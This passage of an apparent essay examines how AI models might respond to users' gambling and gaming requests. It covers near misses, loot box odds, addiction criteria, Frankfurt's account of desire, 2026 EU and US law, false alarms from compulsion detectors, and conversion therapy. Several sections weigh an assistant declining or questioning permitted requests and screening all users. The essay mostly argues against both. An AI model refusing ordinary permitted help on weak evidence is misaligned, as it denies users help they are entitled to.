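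A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two cherries on the line and a third just above it. In *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry* (2009), Clark, Lawrence and colleagues had people play a simple two-reel slot machine. The players found near misses less pleasant than other losses, but near misses made them want to play more, at least when they had chosen the winning picture themselves. Near misses also activated some of the brain areas that responded to wins. This resembles "wanting" without liking, in people rather than rats. The evidence that near misses change what people do is weaker. In *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (2020), Pisklak, Yong and Spetch reviewed the research, ran new experiments with pigeons and people, and found little sign that near misses prolong play.

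Modern slot machines also present some losses as wins. A player might bet £1 across 20 lines and win 30p on one of them. The player has lost 70p, but the machine plays the music and flashes the lights it uses for a win. In *Losses Disguised as Wins in Modern Multi-Line Video Slot Machines*, Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues (2010) measured novice players' arousal by how much they sweated after each spin. The players reacted to these losses about as strongly as to real wins, and more strongly than to ordinary losses.

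The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll spent years among machine gamblers in Las Vegas and interviewed people who designed the machines and casinos. In *Addiction by Design* (2012), she reports that many of the gamblers played less to win than to stay in "the zone", their name for a trance-like state in which time, money and other people faded away. A big win could annoy them because it interrupted play. The industry measured its success partly by players' time on the machine. Schüll met many of these gamblers through self-help and treatment groups, so they may not be typical. For people like them, though, the reward seems to be absorption more than money. A user at 1 a.m. may want the same thing, and an assistant could help them find it in something that costs less.

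### What a rare item costs

A loot box is a container in a video game that a player opens without knowing what is inside. Players can earn some loot boxes by playing, and they buy others with real money or with game currency that they paid for.

Suppose a box costs £2 and has a 1 percent chance of containing the item a player wants. Let N be the average number of boxes a player must buy to get it. The player always buys one box, and 99 percent of the time they are then back where they started, so

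N = 1 + 0.99N

which gives N = 100. The item therefore costs £200 on average. But the average hides a lot of variation, because the chance of still lacking the item after n boxes is 0.99 to the power of n.

| Boxes bought | Money spent | Chance of still lacking the item |
|---|---|---|
| 69 | £138 | 50% |
| 100 | £200 | 37% |
| 230 | £460 | 10% |
| 459 | £918 | 1% |

A player who assumes 100 boxes will be enough is wrong more than a third of the time. If they fail, the remaining cost is still £200 on average, because their earlier purchases don't improve their odds.

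Some games take past failures into account by guaranteeing the item after a certain number of boxes. With a guarantee at the hundredth box, the average cost falls to about £127 and nobody pays more than £200. This protects the unluckiest players, but it also gives people a reason to keep buying. After 60 failures, a player with no guarantee would still need to spend another £200 on average to get the item, while a player with one would need about £66. The second player has spent £120 and would lose that progress by stopping, so buying the next box may now be sensible, even if they wish they had never started.

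### Loot boxes and problem gambling

People who spend more on loot boxes tend to report more gambling problems. *Meta-analysis of the Relationship between Problem Gambling, Excessive Gaming and Loot Box Spending* (2021), by Garea, Drummond and colleagues, pooled the available studies and found a correlation of 0.26. *Loot Boxes, Problem Gambling and Problem Video Gaming* (2022), by Spicer, Nicklin and colleagues, did the same and found 0.27. These correlations are small to moderate, and differences in one measure account for about 7 percent of the variation in the other.

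The correlation has at least three possible explanations. People might learn to enjoy paying for a chance at a reward by buying loot boxes, and so start gambling. People who already have gambling problems might be drawn to loot boxes because they offer a similar thrill. Or something else, such as impulsiveness, might lead the same people to do both. Most of the studies surveyed people only once, which isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

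Following people over time helps somewhat. *The Gamblers of the Future?* (Brooks and Clark, 2023) found that among young adults who didn't gamble, those who spent money on loot boxes were more likely to have started gambling six months later. That is evidence for the first explanation, though impulsive people might simply come across loot boxes before they come across casinos. Even if loot boxes don't cause gambling, a company that earns much of its money from people with gambling problems has a reason to worry about its product.

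### Diagnosis and disowned desires

Doctors have their own ways to decide when gaming or gambling has become a disorder. The World Health Organization's ICD-11, an international classification of diseases, defines gaming disorder by a pattern of behavior with three features:

- The person has impaired control over gaming, such as when they start, how long they play or whether they stop.
- Gaming takes increasing priority over other interests and daily activities.
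- The person continues or plays even more despite negative consequences.

A pattern of gaming counts as gaming disorder only if it causes marked distress or significant impairment in an important area of life. It normally has to last at least 12 months, although a doctor can diagnose severe cases sooner. Some researchers dispute whether gaming disorder should be a diagnosis.

The American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5 (2013) defines gambling disorder as persistent problematic gambling that causes significant impairment or distress. The person must also meet at least four of these nine criteria within 12 months, and a manic episode must not explain the behavior better:

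1. They need to bet more and more money to get the excitement they want.
2. They are restless or irritable when they try to cut down or stop.
3. They have repeatedly tried and failed to control, cut back or stop their gambling.
4. They are often preoccupied with gambling.
5. They often gamble when they feel distressed.
6. After losing money, they often return another day to win it back.
7. They lie to hide how much they gamble.
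8. They have jeopardized or lost an important relationship, job or opportunity because of gambling.
9. They rely on other people for money when gambling leaves them desperate.

The third criterion comes closest to Frankfurt's unwilling addict, since people who repeatedly try to stop usually want to stop. The second also involves an attempt to cut down. But a person can meet four criteria without meeting either of these, and someone might try to stop only because their partner threatened to leave. Impaired control in the ICD-11 doesn't require that the person disown the desire either, since Frankfurt's willing addict couldn't stop if he tried and is delighted about it.

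Diagnosis and Frankfurt's test can therefore disagree in both directions.

| | Meets the criteria for gambling disorder | Doesn't meet them |
|---|---|---|
| Disowns the desire to bet | Has tried to quit five times, lies about it and has lost a job | Bets £5 every Saturday and wishes they had no interest in it |
| Endorses the desire to bet | Bets ever larger sums, thinks of little else, chases losses and has lost a marriage, but considers it worth the price | Enjoys a small weekly bet |

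The person who bets £5 on Saturdays might welcome an assistant that declined to help them bet, although no doctor would treat them for a gambling disorder. For the willing gambler who lost their marriage, a diagnosis gives an assistant good reason to worry about harm, but no reason to claim that the gambler really wants the bet refused.

### Whether an engineered desire has less authority

Suppose a betting app's software detects that a user often plays late at night, so the app offers them a free £10 bet at 1 a.m., which makes them want to bet. In David George's terms, the company has polluted the user's preferences. An assistant that then finds the user a casino seems to finish the company's work. Such a desire may seem to have less authority than one the user came to on their own.

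The obvious reply is that every desire has causes, and people often create desires in others on purpose. A chef wants customers to crave the dumplings, a novelist ends a chapter on a cliffhanger so that readers will stay up too late, and a good chemistry teacher tries to give pupils an interest they didn't ask for. Few of us would want an assistant to discount all of these desires. Frankfurt would agree with the reply, because he treats a desire's history as irrelevant.

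A desire can also seem alien when nobody engineered it. Some Parkinson's drugs can make patients gamble compulsively. The drugs' makers never intended this, but the urge seems no more the patient's own than a slot machine player's does. So the intention to create a desire is neither necessary nor sufficient to discredit it. Anyone who thinks engineering matters needs to identify something more specific about how companies produce cravings.

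A product's design might matter because it conceals facts from the user. A slot machine that presents a 70p loss as a win can mislead people about whether they are winning, and a game that hides its drop rates keeps players from working out what an item costs. A desire that depends on a false belief is a poor guide to what someone wants, just as a thirsty person doesn't really want to drink from a glass they wrongly think contains water. An assistant can correct the belief. If a user says they were one cherry away from the jackpot, it can explain that the near miss doesn't make the next spin more likely to win. But concealment can't explain every case, because many gamblers still have cravings when they know the odds perfectly well.

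Companies can also target people's weaknesses. Sending someone an offer because they have just lost £300 and tend to chase their losses is different from putting a casino on a high street. The offer is timed for when the person's judgment is worst, so the resulting request is weaker evidence of what they prefer. Even so, targeting is mostly a reason to blame the company. Suppose two users have the same craving and the same history, but an offer triggered one craving and an old photograph of a racecourse triggered the other. It would be strange for an assistant to grant only the second user's request.

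The most promising test is whether the person would reject the desire once they understood how it arose. The dumpling eater can learn all about the chef's methods and still want another plate. A player who learns that a game timed its offers to catch them when they were tired may feel used and no longer want the offers to influence them. This test is close to Christman's historical test but more practical for an assistant, which can explain how the desire arose and see how the user responds. The explanation would have to be brief, because a long account of reinforcement schedules would not help a tired user.

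The test has weaknesses too. People may reject a desire for reasons that have little to do with manipulation, as some do with sausages when they learn how butchers make them. They may also still feel a craving after the explanation has led them to disown it. The test shows whether a better-informed person endorses the desire. The engineering matters because it makes a disowned craving more likely, so an assistant has more reason to ask about a desire that a compulsion loop produced than about a taste for dumplings. The assistant already has good evidence that the user who joined the exclusion scheme in January disowns the craving, whoever caused it.

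Engineering the craving makes a larger difference to what the company owes. Frankfurt allows for shared responsibility, so a willing gambler can be responsible for their losses while the company is responsible for the tricks that increased them. Much of the law on addictive design concerns the company's responsibility.

### The law in late 2026

Governments still disagree about whether loot boxes are gambling. *How Does US Consumer Protection Law Apply to Video Game Loot Boxes* (Hoppe, 2026) reports that no federal or state statute in the United States expressly classifies them as gambling. The British government has given the games industry until late January 2027 to carry out a four-point plan, and *UK Loot Box Plan* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the government will consider legislation if progress is too slow.

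A Brazilian court ordered Riot Games to pay about $3 million after a lawsuit claimed that loot boxes in League of Legends unfairly target children (Max, *Brazilian Court Orders Riot To Pay $3 Million Over League Of Legends*, 2026). The same month, PC Games' *Lootboxen sind Glücksspiel, und deshalb muss Blizzard zahlen* (2026) reported a penalty against Blizzard on the grounds that its loot boxes in games such as Overwatch and Hearthstone are gambling for minors.

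The European Union has the most ambitious plans. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a regulation on unfair commercial practices, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It would replace a 2005 directive written before in-app purchases and the attention economy. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a text before it becomes law. It would apply 12 months after it entered into force, and according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual turnover.

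Parts of the proposal address concealment. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, games would have to disclose the odds of paid loot boxes and the real-money value of their virtual currencies. A player could then do the £200 calculation before buying anything. The proposal would also ban deceptive or manipulative interfaces in general and make ten specific practices illegal in all cases, such as falsely claiming that stock is running low.

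Other parts of the proposal protect people whose judgment companies might exploit. Game companies couldn't sell loot boxes or pay-to-win items to anyone under 18, though Petrov (2026), in *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games*, says it is unclear how many games would count as aimed at minors. Adults can also count as vulnerable, because the proposal's definition includes circumstances "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", which might well cover a gambling problem. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that exhaustion, loneliness or money trouble can make almost anyone vulnerable for a while, and that companies can detect this and adapt. But the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that the Commission left out a general ban on personalized advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, even though its own impact assessment had favored one.

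Article 17 of the proposal, on addictive design, comes closest to Frankfurt's concerns. It covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, including autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and some interactions with AI. Companies would mainly have to let users turn these features off, and all players could also disable loot boxes. In principle, an off switch suits both of Frankfurt's addicts without requiring a regulator to decide which of them is right. The unwilling user can turn off a feature they keep failing to resist, and the willing user can leave it on.

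The default matters a lot in practice. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn these features off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that people who enjoy a service may still not want companies to keep them there longer than they intended. Among people who told the Commission they supported EU action on addictive design, 58 percent wanted an opt-in. That group was not neutral, but the low uptake of voluntary deposit limits also supports the objection. However, an off switch that users can reverse at 1 a.m. would protect them much less than GAMSTOP does.

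The proposal also clarifies that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision" (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). Consumer law could therefore cover a design that takes up hours of people's time even if they buy nothing.

A second proposal, the EU KIDS Act of September 2026, is stricter but protects only minors. It would ban social media and video platforms from using designs that are intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) lists examples that cover most of a compulsion loop: notifications that pull minors back, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, rewards for posting, and benefits that users lose if they don't return regularly. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes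 and Palumbo, 2026), these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to include "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

The Commission is already using the Digital Services Act against TikTok. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that the app's addictive design broke the law, partly because infinite scroll could push people into "autopilot mode". *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false". The Commission issued further preliminary findings in July, on the protection of minors, and in November, on "rabbit holes" of similar and potentially harmful videos. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) notes as a weakness in TikTok's defense that the company measures its tools for users by how many people adopt them, which doesn't show whether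 the tools work.

In the United States, change has come mainly through lawsuits. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). Section 230, a US law, shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay, which they argued made people use the platforms for longer and less intentionally. Negligence concerns how much care a company took, so a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that she disowned the desire to scroll.

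Both companies appealed the verdict in July, after the judge refused in June to order a new trial. A campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) was therefore premature in saying that this verdict and one in New Mexico the day before had ended the industry's "free rein to addict and harm children". Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that Meta settled with another teenage plaintiff in October, during a trial over similar claims. Settlements set no precedent, so the Los Angeles appeals will probably matter more to the thousands of similar lawsuits still pending.

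## Telling compulsion from strong preference

A jury deciding whether someone became addicted to an app can hear testimony about years of that person's life. An assistant has far less evidence, and it may mistake someone who loves a game for someone who can't stop playing it. That would be overpathologizing, or treating ordinary or merely intense behavior as a disorder. Researchers have made the same mistake, and an assistant's developers could easily repeat it.

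### Addicted to friends

Researchers have proposed addictions to studying, dancing, tanning, taking selfies and being in love. In *Are we overpathologizing everyday life?* (2015), Billieux, Schimmenti and colleagues warned that recent publications made nearly every daily activity look like a possible addiction. They blamed research that sets out to confirm an addiction instead of asking whether there is one. In *The Pitfalls of Recycling Substance-Use Disorder Criteria to Diagnose Behavioral Addictions*, Flayelle, Schimmenti and colleagues describe the steps in such research. Researchers notice that some people do something a great deal and assume from the start that it is an addiction. They reword the criteria for drug addiction into a questionnaire and survey people with it. They then find that high scorers share some known risk factors for drug addiction, and conclude that the new condition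 needs clinical attention.

Rewording a criterion for drug addiction to fit another behavior can change what the criterion means. Tolerance to a drug means needing more of it to get the same effect. One researcher's version for mobile phones includes the need to replace a working phone with a newer model, which describes many people who simply like new phones.

Satchell, Fido and colleagues (2020) created a satirical addiction scale in *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)*. They took questions from four published scales of Facebook and social media use and replaced the references to social media with "spending time with friends". The questionnaire had 37 statements, such as "It happens that I spend time with friends instead of sleeping". The researchers recruited participants through 11 British universities, and 807 people rated each statement from 1 (strongly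 disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

The questionnaire worked well by the field's usual standards. When 313 people retook it four weeks later, their scores on its three parts correlated with their earlier ones at 0.72 to 0.86. People who scored higher spent more time with friends and tended to take more risks with their health.

The researchers then applied a rule common in studies of social media, which counts people as addicted if they answer 3 ("neither agree nor disagree") or higher on more than half of the statements, in this case at least 19 of 37. Under that rule, 558 people, or 69 percent, counted as addicted to their friends. Under a stricter rule, which requires a 3 or higher on all 37 statements, only five people did, or 0.6 percent.

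Both counts used the same answers, so the difference came from the cut-off. The looser rule also treats having no opinion as a symptom. Satchell and colleagues add that researchers chose such cut-offs without checking what scores are normal, and most people are fairly keen on company.

The satire shows that a measure can be stable and correlate with plausible things without detecting a disorder. For example, a developer could label users compulsive if they mention a game every day, play late and say it cheers them up. The label would probably predict long sessions very well, but it would also apply to a great many happy players. The satire doesn't rule out compulsive social media use, though. Apps, unlike friends, send notifications timed to bring people back, and someone who has neglected their studies for an app may be in real trouble.

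### The dispute over gaming disorder

In November 2016, 26 scholars wrote to the World Health Organization asking it to drop its proposed diagnosis of gaming disorder. Their letter appeared as *Scholars' open debate paper on the World Health Organization ICD-11 Gaming Disorder* (Aarseth, Bean and colleagues, 2017). The scholars accepted that some gamers have serious problems, but doubted that a new disorder was the right explanation.

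They argued that the research was poor, because few studies involved patients and joke or extreme answers had inflated survey estimates. They also objected that criteria borrowed from drug use and gambling would also fit healthy players who think about games a lot, play to improve their mood or lie to their parents about how long they play.

Their third objection was that some people may play heavily to cope with a different problem, which a diagnosis of gaming disorder would hide. Flayelle and colleagues describe a similar case, a young woman who seemed addicted to her phone. Her use was out of control and damaging her work and social life. But she was using the phone to try repeatedly to reach her boyfriend for reassurance when she was distressed. Treatment aimed at her phone use would have missed the reason for it.

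Supporters of the diagnosis made two main replies. *Functional impairment matters in the screening and diagnosis of gaming disorder* points out that the ICD-11 diagnosis requires gaming to impair the person's functioning, so an enthusiastic player whose life is going well doesn't qualify. *Including gaming disorder in the ICD-11* (2018) argues that the critics overlooked the needs of patients and public health. It also warns that the gaming industry may want to escape responsibility and that media scholars' arguments could help it do so.

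The second reply is weaker than the first, because Aarseth and colleagues had declared that they took no money from the media industry, and an argument that suits a company can still be correct. The first reply, that the diagnosis requires impairment, answers the worry about healthy players as long as whoever applies the diagnosis checks for impairment. It doesn't answer the worry about people like the woman with the phone, whose life was plainly impaired.

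The World Health Organization kept the diagnosis. *Sharpening the focus on gaming disorder* reports that psychologists and psychiatrists in several countries welcomed it, while gaming industry associations and some academics still objected. A 2021 study that Flayelle and colleagues summarize partly supports both sides. An international panel of experts rated the proposed criteria over several rounds and agreed that loss of control, continued play despite harm, and conflict with the rest of life were good signs of a disorder. They considered tolerance, deceiving others, and playing to escape a bad mood weak signs, and these are close to the ones that Aarseth and colleagues had criticized. All three have counterparts in the DSM-5 criteria for gambling disorder, so a developer who adapted that list to identify compulsive video gamers would be relying partly on the weakest evidence.

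Expert agreement cannot replace studies that follow patients over time, and there are still too few of these. Musetti, Floros and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11*, report continuing debate about the diagnosis's validity and whether it applies across cultures. *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions*, an analysis of earlier systematic reviews on gaming, eating, sex, buying, working and exercise, finds that the field lacks rigorous data on how long such problems last and how badly they impair people. The status of excessive smartphone use and binge-watching is even less settled. *Craving as a transdiagnostic marker of addiction?* notes that researchers still dispute whether these are addictions at all, and says that the boundary between intense engagement and addiction urgently needs clarifying.

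### Control, harm and persistence

*How can we conceptualize behavioral addiction without pathologizing common behaviors* (Kardefelt-Winther, Heeren and colleagues, 2017) proposes a definition centered on significant and persistent impairment of a person's life, with exclusions meant to keep ordinary behavior from being classed as addiction. This definition and the ICD-11's requirement of impaired control suggest asking whether the person can stop when they try, whether the behavior is doing them serious harm, and whether this has gone on for a long time.

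How long a behavior has lasted matters because people often go through phases. *Natural course of behavioral addictions*, a five-year study cited in the Concordance analysis, found that excessive involvement in the behaviors it followed was often temporary. An assistant that notices three weeks of heavy play therefore has little reason to suspect a disorder. But a temporary problem can still be an addiction, since many people also stop misusing drugs on their own.

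An earlier definition of behavioral addiction excluded behavior that is better understood as a way of coping. A critic replied that people who drink to cope can still have an alcohol use disorder, so coping shouldn't rule out a behavioral addiction. Billieux, van Rooij and colleagues largely accepted this objection in *Behavioural Addiction Open Definition 2.0* (2017) and narrowed the exclusion to temporary coping that is an expected response to common stresses or losses. Under the new wording, someone who plays games all day for a month after their father dies doesn't have an addiction. If they are still doing it three years later and have lost their job, they might have one.

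Another exclusion, for wilful choices, protects hobbies and passions. The team accepted that people usually take up rewarding activities wilfully, even those that later become problems, but answered that once an activity is a problem, the person has lost control of it and no longer chooses it wilfully. This makes the exclusion nearly redundant, because applying it requires already knowing whether the person has lost control. It also fits Frankfurt's willing addict badly, since he takes the drug of his own free will although he couldn't stop.

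To see how the tests work, suppose Maya and Daniel each play the same online strategy game for 35 hours a week, often until 3 a.m. Both think about it at work, play to unwind after a bad day, and play more than they did last year. Both ask an assistant for help planning their next match.

Maya stopped playing for three weeks before an exam. She missed the game, passed the exam, and went back to playing. She sees her friends, many of whom also play, and her work hasn't suffered. Daniel has uninstalled the game four times in 18 months and reinstalled it within days each time. He has had two warnings at work for missing morning shifts, and most nights he means to stop at 11.

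Maya and Daniel differ in what happens when each has a reason to stop. An assistant can't tell them apart from a log of their playing time, or from questions about preoccupation, mood or increasing use. Maya is highly engaged, and an assistant has no more reason to question her than to question a keen marathon runner. Daniel shows impaired control, harm and persistence, although even he might be playing to avoid something worse, such as depression.

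### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a developer builds a detector to find people like Daniel and tests it on 10,000 users, 2 percent of whom are compulsive. The detector flags 90 percent of the compulsive users (its sensitivity) and leaves 95 percent of the others unflagged (its specificity). These figures are illustrative.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsive | 180 | 20 | 200 |
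| Not compulsive | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flagged users are compulsive, or about 27 percent. Nearly three in four alarms are false, even though the detector is right about 95 percent of the non-compulsive users, because there are 49 times as many of them. In general,

share of flagged users who are true cases = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

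which here is 0.018/(0.018 + 0.049).

Catching every compulsive user would raise the share only to 29 percent. Raising the specificity to 99 percent instead would increase it to 65 percent, but even a specificity of 95 percent may be optimistic. To measure specificity, the developer needs to know independently who is compulsive, and the dispute over gaming disorder suggests that this is hard to establish.

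The errors would also be concentrated on certain users. A detector that relies on hours and enthusiasm would flag Maya repeatedly and almost never flag someone who plays on Sundays. If false alarms were random, each user would get one occasionally and could ignore it.

Having a reason to suspect a problem before running the detector improves the odds most. Suppose half of the users who have asked for help to stop are compulsive. If the detector is as accurate for these users as for everyone else, about 95 percent of the flags it raises among them will be correct. An assistant that looks for compulsion only after a user has raised the subject therefore makes far fewer mistakes than one that screens everybody.

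### The cost of each mistake

If the assistant acts on every flag, it reaches 180 people who may need help and bothers 490 who don't. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the assistant acts. Asking "Do you want to keep going, or were you planning to stop?" takes Maya a few seconds, and it is probably worth asking if it gets even a few people like Daniel to bed. Refusing to discuss the game would be much harder to justify, and contacting someone's family because of a flag that is usually wrong would be indefensible.

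False alarms can harm people. Aarseth and colleagues warned that a diagnosis would stigmatize millions of healthy players and add to conflict between parents and children. They pointed to reports of physical and psychological abuse at camps in some countries where children undergo military regimens for supposed gaming addiction. An assistant's words alone are unlikely to do that much harm, but a parent who saw that an assistant had labelled their child compulsive might well take it as a diagnosis.

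For adults, the more common harm would be condescension. If a professional poker player asks about bet sizes and the assistant responds with a helpline number, it has mistaken their job for an illness. A novelist writing about a gambler may get the same response.

The detector would also have to monitor all 10,000 people, including the 9,800 with no problem, and record when they talk about gambling, how late and in what mood. People who know this may stop mentioning gambling, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to stop, which would make the detector worse at finding compulsive users. If half of the compulsive users it would have caught kept quiet and nobody else did, it would flag 90 compulsive users and the same 490 others, and the share of correct flags would drop to 16 percent.

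A single missed case can be far more serious than a single false alarm. One of the 20 people the detector overlooks might lose their savings. The argument for making gaming disorder a diagnosis rests largely on such people, who may find it easier to get treatment if their problem has a recognized name. The assistant can still give them some help without detecting anyone, by warning everyone who asks for a betting site about unlicensed operators and telling them how to set a deposit limit. An occasional gambler loses almost nothing by reading a sentence they didn't need. Stronger measures, such as declining a request, need better evidence about the particular person.

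### What people say and what they do

The user's own words are one source of that evidence, but self-reports aren't always reliable. The 69 percent who were "addicted" to their friends had all described themselves, but researchers had written the complaints for them and counted indifference as agreement. Someone who writes, without being asked, "I've deleted this game four times and I keep reinstalling it" has chosen the complaint, and it describes failed attempts to stop, not just enthusiasm. *Transdiagnostic or Disorder Specific?* similarly draws its indicators of addiction from people who have lived with one, partly because researchers had often borrowed criteria without checking that they fit.

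What Daniel says is also the best evidence of whether he disowns his desire to play. But people can be badly wrong about how much control they have. Even if Daniel sincerely says that he could stop whenever he liked, his four attempts to stop are better evidence of whether he can.

The most informative evidence compares what a person does with what they said they would do. If Daniel tells the assistant on Monday that he will log off at 11 all week, then asks it about tactics at 3 a.m. on five of the next seven nights, he has missed his own target. The assistant doesn't need a theory of how much gaming is too much. Maya plays the same hours but gives it no cause for concern, because she says she will play until 3 and does. A single broken resolution means little, since most people sometimes stay up later than they planned. Several in a row would justify asking Daniel about them, and he could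 reply that he changed his mind because a tournament was on.

The user who asks for a casino at 1 a.m. already gave this kind of evidence with the January exclusion, and the assistant can take that evidence seriously without first establishing that the user has a gambling disorder.

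## When shame makes people disown a desire

The January exclusion is good evidence that the user disowns the desire to bet. But people sometimes disown a desire because others have taught them to be ashamed of it, and an assistant that helps them fight that desire may add to the harm.

Suppose Samuel is 24 and gay, and his family and church brought him up to be ashamed of it. To stop being attracted to men, he has spent six years trying prayer, willpower and avoiding men he likes. He asks an AI assistant to help him get rid of the attraction.

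In Frankfurt's terms, Samuel closely resembles the unwilling addict. He has a strong first-order desire, a second-order desire not to have it, and a second-order volition that it not move him. He also has a long history of sincere but failed attempts to overcome it, which was a sign of compulsion in the case of Daniel, the gamer. So if an assistant should help users overcome the desires they disown, it apparently should help Samuel find conversion therapy, meaning any practice that tries to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity.

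The case for compliance supports the same conclusion. Unlike the user at 1 a.m., who asks for the opposite of what they endorse, Samuel endorses what he asks for, so neither position gives the assistant a reason to hesitate. Someone who denies that higher-order desires have automatic authority can hesitate, since Samuel's considered judgment may represent him no better than Huckleberry Finn's did. But they still have to explain why Samuel's disavowal is flawed in a way the gambler's isn't.

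### Whether people can change their orientation

The easiest reply is that conversion therapy doesn't work, so recommending it would serve Samuel's endorsed desire no better than a fake cure would serve the addict's.

According to Lefevor, Rosik and colleagues (2026) in *A Preregistered, Prospective, Longitudinal Examination*, an American Psychological Association task force concluded in 2009 that no recent study was rigorous enough to establish whether efforts to change sexual orientation were effective or safe. It also concluded that such efforts were unlikely to reduce same-sex attraction and that some people had experienced harm. The association later adopted a resolution against such efforts.

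Most research since then has relied on people's memories, which fit their present views. Those who have given up trying to change tend to remember the attempt as harmful, while those still trying describe it as helpful. Lefevor and colleagues therefore surveyed the same people in 2022 and 2024. The 315 participants with full data were current or former Latter-day Saints, most of whom identified as LGBTQ+. The research team included conservatives and liberals, and registered its methods in advance.

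About three-quarters of the participants had tried to change at some point, but only 43 were still trying in 2022 or had stopped within the past year. The study counted any effort, including avoidance, self-control and prayer, so its results are more relevant to attempts like Samuel's than to therapy in particular.

| | Trying in 2022, or recently stopped | Not trying in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Depression in 2022 (0 to 27) | 9.7 | 6.9 |
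| Depression in 2024 | 7.8 | 5.9 |
| Suicidality in 2022 (3 to 18) | 7.5 | 7.6 |
| Suicidality in 2024 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Change in same-sex attraction (7-point scale) | +0.04 | −0.03 |

Attraction hardly changed in either group. The group that was trying was small, but the spread of its answers makes it unlikely that trying reduced same-sex attraction by more than about 0.2 points on average. A few people could still have changed without affecting the average much.

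The results on depression are harder to interpret. People who were trying to change were more depressed, and the gap had narrowed but not closed two years later. But they may have been more depressed before they began, the overall test for differences in health in 2024 was not statistically significant, and only 57 percent of the people surveyed in 2022 responded again. The study is decent evidence that trying to change is associated with depression, but weaker evidence that trying to change causes it.

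### The dispute over suicide

A larger study, using a nationally representative sample of American sexual minority adults, did find a link between sexual orientation change efforts and suicidality. Meyer and Blosnich (2022) summarize its results in a commentary, *Absence of behavioral harm following non-efficacious sexual orientation change efforts*. People who had been through change efforts had twice the odds of ever having had suicidal thoughts, 75 percent higher odds of having planned an attempt, and 88 percent higher odds of an attempt that caused minor injury.

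The sociologist Paul Sullins objected that the study didn't establish whether the suicidality came before or after the change efforts, and that it did too little to rule out other causes. For example, if growing up in a rejecting family made people more likely both to try to change and to have suicidal thoughts, those who had tried to change would have more suicidal thoughts on average even if trying had no effect.

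| | Tried to change | Of these, had suicidal thoughts | Never tried | Of these, had suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people from rejecting families | 400 | 120 (30%) | 600 | 180 (30%) |
| 1,000 people from accepting families | 50 | 5 (10%) | 950 | 95 (10%) |
| Total | 450 | 125 (28%) | 1,550 | 275 (18%) |

Within each kind of family, trying makes no difference to the odds of suicidal thoughts. But in the whole sample, those odds are 78 percent higher among people who tried, which is similar to the real increases.

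Sullins (2022), in *Absence of Behavioral Harm Following Non-efficacious Sexual Orientation Change Efforts*, reanalyzed data on 1,518 people from the same survey. He compared the current distress and behavior of people who had and hadn't been through change efforts, and concluded that the efforts caused no lasting behavioral harm. Meyer and Blosnich, who worked on the original study, argue that his solutions to the problems of timing and confounding are flawed. His approach also can't detect some harms. If someone was suicidal during conversion therapy in 1995 and has since recovered, a question about the past year will miss it, and no survey can include people who died.

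Sullins has also reported successes. In *What Sexual Orientation Change Efforts Change* (2024), 23 of 72 men who had completed change efforts said they had shifted from mainly homosexual to mainly heterosexual attraction. But the men were an extremely religious convenience sample and reported their own change, so Samuel can't use the 32 percent figure to estimate his own chance of success. Another study, *Sex Differences in Reported Effectiveness and Psychosocial Effects*, reports average psychological benefits of 2.97 points for women and 2.57 for men who had therapy. The corresponding figures without therapy were 2.71 and 2.37, so therapy can explain little of the benefit.

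An assistant can therefore tell Samuel that change is unlikely and that people who attempt it are often depressed, though researchers still dispute how far the attempts cause suicidality. That is reason enough not to recommend conversion therapy, but it doesn't fully answer the counterexample. If a safe pill reliably made people heterosexual, many of us would still be uneasy about an assistant that ordered it for Samuel as soon as he asked.

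### Talk therapy and the client's own goals

The US Supreme Court considered the case of Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor in Colorado whose approach is close to what a defender of endorsed desires would recommend. According to her complaint, she sets no goals for her clients and helps them reach their own. Some are content with their sexual orientation and want help with their families. Others, including minors, want to reduce same-sex attraction, and she tries to help them too, using only conversation.

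A 2019 Colorado law forbids licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allows them to support a minor's exploration of identity or gender transition. In March 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 in *Chiles v. Salazar* that the law discriminates by viewpoint when Colorado applies it to the talk therapy of Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor. Lower courts had asked only whether the law was a reasonable way to pursue a legitimate aim. The justices held that those courts should have used a stricter test, which requires a state to show that its restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

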